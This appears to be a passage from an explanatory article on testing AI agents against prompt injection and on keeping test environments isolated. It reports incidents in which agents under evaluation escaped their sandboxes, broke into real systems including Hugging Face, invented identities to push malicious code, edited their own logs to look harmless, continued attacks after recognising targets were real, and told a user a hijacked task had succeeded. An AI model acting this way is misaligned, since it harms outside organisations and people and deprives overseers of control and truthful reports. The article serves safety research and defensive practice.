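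Some of that drop is probably due to chance. Suppose every attack works in 40% of runs on both agents. If researchers keep only the attacks that worked in one run on the simple agent, about 40% of those will work in a run on the real product, even though the two agents are equally vulnerable. Some models also had trouble using the products' tools. GPT-4o-mini completed only 21% of its ordinary tasks in Claude Code and 14% in Codex CLI, and an agent that fails at ordinary tasks may also fail to carry out an attack. The researchers did not retry attacks that had failed on the simple agent, so the comparison would miss any that work only on the real products.

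### How realistic are invented tools?

In ToolEmu, a language model invents the tools' replies. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) puts a ToolEmu test at about 15 minutes, compared with eight hours for a real isolated system. It also reports a 2023 validation in which people judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged to be real risks and the rest to be false alarms. This validation does not show how many dangers ToolEmu missed, because people judged only the failures it had flagged.

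Simulated tools can be much more realistic when the simulator has more information. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) simulated the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of a session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases at first, and in 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, once the simulator could consult the original session, the matching code, past tool replies and read-only network services. Outside researchers rarely have that information about a commercial product.

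A researcher can connect an agent to real services through test accounts instead of using mock tools. *LivePI* (2026) describes running the agent OpenClaw on a rented server with test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram. A mock email tool can record an attempt to send a message, but it may not reproduce the account's contacts and permissions or show whether the message would arrive.

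Results also depend on how the user responds. In six of the mock-mailbox runs, the assistant asked for permission to send the message. Having a language model answer as the user would not have shown the researcher how many real people would agree. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative and objected less often when something went wrong.

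Outsiders also cannot copy a system they don't know exists. In September 2026, Check Point Research reported that data could pass between separate ChatGPT accounts through a shared internal service, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. OpenAI has since shut down the service, and eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* reports that the path had closed by the time Check Point finished its report. A laboratory copy built from public documentation would not have included the service, so even thousands of runs would have missed the flaw.

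### Faults in the test software

Test software can also misreport what happened inside the copy. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited one prompt-injection benchmark and found four faults that produced believable but wrong results. Shaw then wrote new test software to prevent them. Applied to the mock mailbox, the faults and remedies would look like this:

| Fault | Example in the mock mailbox | How Shaw's software prevents it |
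|---|---|---|
| The planted text never reaches the agent | The attacker's email is missing, but the run still counts as an attack | The researcher gives the text an exact location, such as a particular email. The test will not start if that location is missing or the task never involves reading it |
| The software counts the tool, not the action | The user asks for a reply to a colleague, and the software counts the reply as a leak | An attack succeeds only if a single tool call has the right details, such as the attacker's address |
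| The software blames a defence for unrelated failures | The assistant cannot find a file that the researcher forgot to create, and the software reports that the defence blocked the task | Each test has its own complete set of emails, files and data |
| Nobody can check the result | The researcher saved only the percentages | The software saves every tool call, its result and the versions used |

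In the original benchmark, 39 of the 43 planted texts never reached the agent. The agent often received the same default text instead, so the test mostly repeated one attack although it appeared to cover many.

To measure the effect of counting tools instead of actions, Shaw scored the records of the same 258 attack runs both ways. The original method gave a success rate of 21.7%, but the correct rate was 1.2%, so it had counted 53 harmless runs as successful attacks. This is strong evidence of a scoring error because nothing else differed between the two results.

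Over 282 runs, the third fault raised the apparent rate of wrongly blocked legitimate tasks from 6.7% to 10.3%. The original results contained a clue, because the benchmark counted many tasks as wrongly blocked even when the agent had no defence that could block anything.

The largest correction concerned a small open model, llama3.1:8b. The original benchmark gave attacks on it a 62.8% success rate, while Shaw's software found no successes in 43 attacks. The model read the planted text in 41 of those attacks, so it could have followed it. But Shaw had changed the attacks as well as the scoring. The original benchmark mostly used one crude text, and the model might still follow that text while ignoring the subtler ones that replaced it. Zero successes in 43 attacks is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%. Shaw concludes that the reported vulnerability was not confirmed by a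 valid test, not that the model is safe.

Shaw also gave each model ten simple tasks that required tools, to distinguish models that were safe from those that simply could not use tools. gemma4:12b completed all ten, although the original benchmark had suggested that it could not use tools. qwen2.5-coder:7b completed none, so Shaw called its security unmeasurable.

OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra obeyed one of 43 attacks when it had no defence, and told the user only that the task had succeeded. None of the three defences Shaw tried made a statistically detectable difference. So few attacks succeeded that the defences had little to reduce, and even a fall in the success rate from 60% to 35% would take 62 attacks per defence to detect reliably.

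The audit covered one benchmark, and the new software has only five mock tools, so the study does not show how common these faults are elsewhere. Shaw has released the software but is withholding the full set of attacks until the final version of the paper is public.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently in a laboratory if it can tell that nobody is using it for real. For *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked 12 models to distinguish test transcripts from real conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every type of conventional test and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

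*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activity of all six models it examined also differed between test prompts and real ones. None of these results shows that a model acts on the difference. If a model does, a laboratory test could understate or overstate the live product's vulnerability. A model that suspects a test might resist an instruction that it would follow in real use, or it might follow one that it would otherwise resist, because forwarding an invented email harms nobody.

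The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But an outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

A model could easily recognise the mock mailbox as a test, because it holds so few messages and one includes a conspicuous code. The researcher could add receipts, newsletters and old conversations, then repeat the experiment. If the failure rate fell from 30% to 10%, she would know that the original figure depended on an unrealistic mailbox. If it stayed the same, she would have less reason to worry that the mailbox had affected the result, although the model might have recognised both versions as tests.

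### How long does a result last?

Even an accurate result can become outdated, and a result from one live service may not hold for another. In tests by Isbarov and colleagues, two attacks that worked on GPT-5 failed on the newer GPT-5.4. One planted instruction failed in all five runs on both GitHub and GitLab but succeeded in all five on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

A product can change without being renamed. Williams and colleagues found that the typical variation in misbehaviour rates during one model's deployment was larger than the change from one model to the next. They could not tell how much of this variation came from updates to the vendor's private instructions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that attacks, tools, models and defences all change, which limits what tests such as AgentDojo and ToolEmu can cover.

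### What decoys can show

A laboratory test also cannot show which attacks criminals are using. In *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, the security vendor Zenity argues that AI security researchers mostly study their own attacks and need to watch real ones. Zenity therefore put decoy AI agents, model servers and other services on the internet, across several cloud providers and regions. The decoys held no sensitive data, and Zenity limited what an attacker could reach through them.

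Zenity reports that attackers found the decoys almost immediately. Some tried newly published vulnerabilities within a day, while others tried to use the model servers at the owner's expense. This is good evidence that criminals look for exposed AI systems. But Zenity benefits commercially if customers think such attacks are common, and the post gives no totals that would let readers judge whether they are.

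Decoys show what attackers try, but not how often those attacks would succeed against a well-defended product. They also attract a particular kind of attacker. Zenity's examples mainly involve people scanning the internet for exposed servers, so they reveal little about someone who emails a planted instruction to one person. A skilled attacker may recognise a decoy and leave, so a decoy that records few attacks does not prove that a real product is safe.

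### Connecting the copy to the product

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) recommends moving from simulation to a separate test version of the real application, and then to limited, monitored use in which people approve any action with serious consequences. Vendors can usually do this more easily than outside researchers, who can still make a small live check if the vendor's policy permits it.

To test the email assistant, she would use two accounts of her own and the same invented messages. She would first openly ask the live assistant to forward the dental message, to check that it can. She would then test the planted instruction in up to ten new conversations, stopping at the first leak if the policy allows only the minimum proof. One leak would show that the live product can fail. If the product leaked 30% of the time, as the copy did, ten runs without a leak would happen only about 3% of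 the time. That result would therefore suggest that this wording works less often on the product than on the copy, but the true rate could still be as high as about 28%.

The vendor can replay the test with its real filters and private instructions, and can see which protection stopped an attack. Williams and colleagues tried a broader form of replay at OpenAI. They took the beginnings of real conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and compared the rates of misbehaviour this predicted with the rates after release. When a rate changed substantially, the predicted direction was correct 84% of the time. But for one behaviour, in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and pretended to have searched, the predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the live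 one, so even a vendor's own tests can give wrong results about the live product.

Readers also have to trust the vendor's account of a replay, and a vendor may at first fail to reproduce an attack, as GitHub did with Comment and Control. A vendor's result is easier to judge if the vendor reports the product version, the number of runs and which protections were on.

Whether or not anyone tests the live product, the researcher can list the copy's known differences. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) groups such differences under four headings, borrowed from the mathematics of decision-making: observation, action, transition (what happens after an action) and reward (how the outcome is scored). For the mock mailbox, her list might be:

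| Heading | Mock mailbox | Live assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 12 invented messages, unfiltered | A full mailbox, possibly filtered |
| Action | List, read and send messages | Possibly more tools |
| Transition | The sending tool saves every message to a file | The vendor may block the message or require approval |
| Reward | A failure means that the code appears in a message to the attacker | Real harm depends on what the attacker learns |

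A short statement can also prevent a misunderstanding. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) states that it adapted published defences to its own agent, so the results may not apply to the original systems.

The kind of evidence determines what the researcher can claim:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt agent with the vendor's model | The model leaked data at this rate in this set-up | The live product leaks at the same rate |
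| Vendor's client software on an isolated machine | This version allows or blocks this action | The vendor's hosted services have the same flaw |
| One leak between her own live accounts | The product could leak data on that date | Most attempts succeed |
| Ten live runs without a leak | This wording probably works less than 30% of the time | The product is safe |
| Vendor's replay | The attack works at this rate with the stated protections | Other wordings or later versions give the same result |
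| Decoys | Attackers are trying this method | The method works on the product |

If the policy prohibits a live check and the vendor will not replay the test, the researcher can still report her laboratory result as a reason to investigate. She could accurately title her paper "The assistant's model forwarded a private message in 12 of 40 laboratory runs," but not "The assistant leaks private email," because she has never seen the live product do it.

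## How is a test environment kept away from live services?

A laboratory copy protects outsiders only if the agent inside it cannot reach their systems. In 2026, several organisations discovered that agents had reached real systems during tests. These tests were all riskier than an experiment with a mock mailbox, because they measured how well AI models could attack computers, usually with some safety filters switched off. But a careless researcher could make some of the same mistakes in a mailbox experiment.

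### What went wrong in 2026

Irregular, a contractor that runs security tests for AI companies, gave models fictional targets to break into. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told its Claude models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations.

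In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. The model took login credentials and reached several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another run, a model published a harmful software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the remaining run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

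OpenAI (2026) described a similar case from Irregular's tests in August. A fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the website at that domain. Neither company names the site, so it is unclear whether they described the same one. Meta and Google also confirmed cases in Irregular's tests.

OpenAI's own tests had stronger barriers, which failed for a different reason. OpenAI (2026) explained in July that its agents had no direct internet access but got online by exploiting previously unknown vulnerabilities. They then broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for answers to the ExploitGym benchmark. They also used four accounts on other online services.

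The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access because it wanted to measure what they could do with the resources of a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

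The 8% figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in other tests. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The rate also varied by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, while the other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

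### Which safeguards would have helped?

The incidents support some common precautions better than others:

| Safeguard | Cases that support it |
|---|---|
| No outbound network connection by default | Irregular's and AISI's tests |
| Invented data, addresses and credentials | None directly, although OpenAI's agents obtained real credentials inside its network |
| Fictional targets with no real namesakes | Irregular's tests |
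| A check of the isolation before each run | Irregular's tests |
| Logs that someone monitors during the test | All of the cases |
| A rule for stopping and restarting | OpenAI's and AISI's tests |
| A named person who tells affected parties | None, so this is only good practice |

The agents in Irregular's and AISI's tests could not have reached real systems so easily without an outbound connection. But closing the connection makes a test less realistic, and Isbarov and colleagues found that simulators miss attacks that depend on a product's real surroundings. A tester can often compensate by copying the necessary software or websites into the test environment beforehand, or by allowing connections only to a short list of addresses. AISI is now building more precise network controls, and its evaluators will have to justify internet access each time.

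Permitting only a few connections doesn't isolate a test environment if one of them is weak. OpenAI's agents could use an internal service to install software, and they exploited flaws in it. OpenAI is therefore adding barriers so that one compromised component can't open a route to the internet or to other internal networks. Testers also need to separate runs from one another, because agents at both OpenAI and AISI found messages left by other agents and used the information in them.

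Names are easier to get right, because internet authorities reserve endings such as .test and .example that nobody can use to register a real website. Invented software needs equally careful names, since the harmful package that Claude published took its name from the fictional scenario. Real names inside the environment can also mislead an agent. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that AISI's agent wrongly connected a real developer's projects with its target after the developer's email domain appeared in records inside the test environment.

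If a mock mailbox contains only invented credentials, no real password is exposed if it leaks. Invented credentials would not have stopped these agents, which found real ones elsewhere. The tester should also keep her own working passwords and access keys where the agent cannot read them.

Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if its instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. AISI's experience gives reason to doubt that instructions are enough. According to OpenAI, AISI's instructions identified the networks agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, although they did not explain how agents could use the open internet. Instructions also need to be true. Anthropic had told the Claude models that they had no internet access, so in their written reasoning they often treated real systems as part of the simulation.

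### Checking, watching and stopping

Before starting the agent, a tester can check the isolation by trying to open her own web page from inside the environment. If the page loads, she does not begin the run. This check would probably have exposed the open connection in Irregular's tests. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but neither company knew about the connection until July. When two organisations share a test, both should check, since each may assume that the other has closed the connection.

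The same check would not have revealed the unknown vulnerabilities at OpenAI, which had already tested its isolation. Logs and monitoring are more useful there. They also help afterwards. Anthropic could find its April incident in July only because it had kept records of the runs. The tester should store the logs where the agent can't alter them. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code from AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

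But a log does not limit the damage until somebody reads it. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and its general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began. OpenAI had a system that monitors agents' written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the system might do less well against an unfamiliar problem.

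Somebody needs the authority to stop a test once there is an alert. AISI ended every run and isolated the relevant machines within an hour. OpenAI could have stopped its tests earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of those messages. Staff repaired the affected service and the tests resumed. By 8 July, agents had regained access to the internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

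OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after an alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. It is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The restart decision might have made more difference in July, because the tests resumed before the company understood what the agents were doing.

A tester can't rely on the model to stop itself. In all four runs with the real website, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 eventually identified the target as real in its reasoning but continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered whether the software registry was real and wrongly concluded that it was not. A newer research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

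Tests also need a limit on time or effort, especially if some tasks may be impossible. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the Hugging Face attack. At AISI, faulty instructions made the challenge appear impossible in some runs. Agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the necessary instructions, so the apparent impossibility was not the only cause.

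A researcher using the mock mailbox could run the agent in a container that can connect only to the vendor's model, much as Li and colleagues did with their relay. A script could check before each of the 80 runs that no other address is reachable, and stop the whole batch if the log shows an attempt to contact one. She would restart the batch only after finding out what caused the attempt.

Her experiment is probably much less dangerous than OpenAI's tests. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. But a researcher who rebuilds a product from its documentation replaces those parts with her own, so she may lose some of that protection without realising it.

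### What does a tester owe an affected outsider?

The owners of the real systems never agreed to take part in the test, and a vendor cannot use its safe harbor to give permission on their behalf. The tester should tell them what the agent did and when, which data it reached, and which credentials they need to replace. They may not find out any other way. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

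Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It had identified all three incidents by Friday and sent notices to the organisations on Monday. That was fairly quick, but an incomplete warning on Friday would have given them the weekend to replace stolen credentials. Anthropic published its account on 30 July, without naming the organisations, while it was still trying to contact the third. Waiting for every reply could have delayed publication indefinitely.

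Hugging Face knew about the break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and that OpenAI asked it the next day, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence of its own involvement on 20 July and acknowledged it publicly a day later. A named person responsible for notices could not have told Hugging Face sooner, because nobody at OpenAI had connected the attack to its agents.

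The affected outsider may be a person rather than a company. In the AISI case, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the open-source maintainer that the proposed code was malicious. SC Media reports that the student did not know he was arguing with AI agents, and that he began to doubt himself when a second account defended the code. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious. People in his position need to know that they were dealing with an AI system under test, even if the attack failed.

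AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. A tester should also delete any private data the agent copied, but keep a record of what it accessed. If the agent exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability, the tester should report it to the vendor through the ordinary disclosure process, as OpenAI did after its agents exploited an internal service.

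### How much do organisations reveal afterwards?

Manifold Security keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which AI agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The ledger had 59 entries on 30 October, covering July 2025 to September 2026, and not all came from tests. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Organisations fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents and the exact model and version in 12%.

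Manifold is an AI security company, so it may profit if customers worry about such incidents. The ledger also leaves out anything that organisations never made public.

The median of 70 days can include time before anyone noticed a problem, so it does not show how long organisations typically kept quiet. At least 91 days passed between Anthropic's earliest incident and its public account, but Anthropic published only seven days after starting its review. AISI published about ten days after its agents' first unsanctioned action. Better monitoring could therefore shorten the delay even if organisations took just as long to publish what they found.

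The low figure for root causes is harder to excuse, although a full explanation may require sensitive records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out an agent's written reasoning. Such reasoning helped Anthropic explain why its models had attacked real systems, but the company withheld most of the transcripts to protect the affected organisations. An independent reviewer can examine such records without publishing them. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents and published their own report. Anthropic and AISI also planned reviews by METR.

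The industry has no standard way to report these incidents. In August 2026, more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed a framework called the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents and preserve detailed records of what went wrong. Irregular is preparing a paper on how to contain security tests, and OpenAI plans to contribute.
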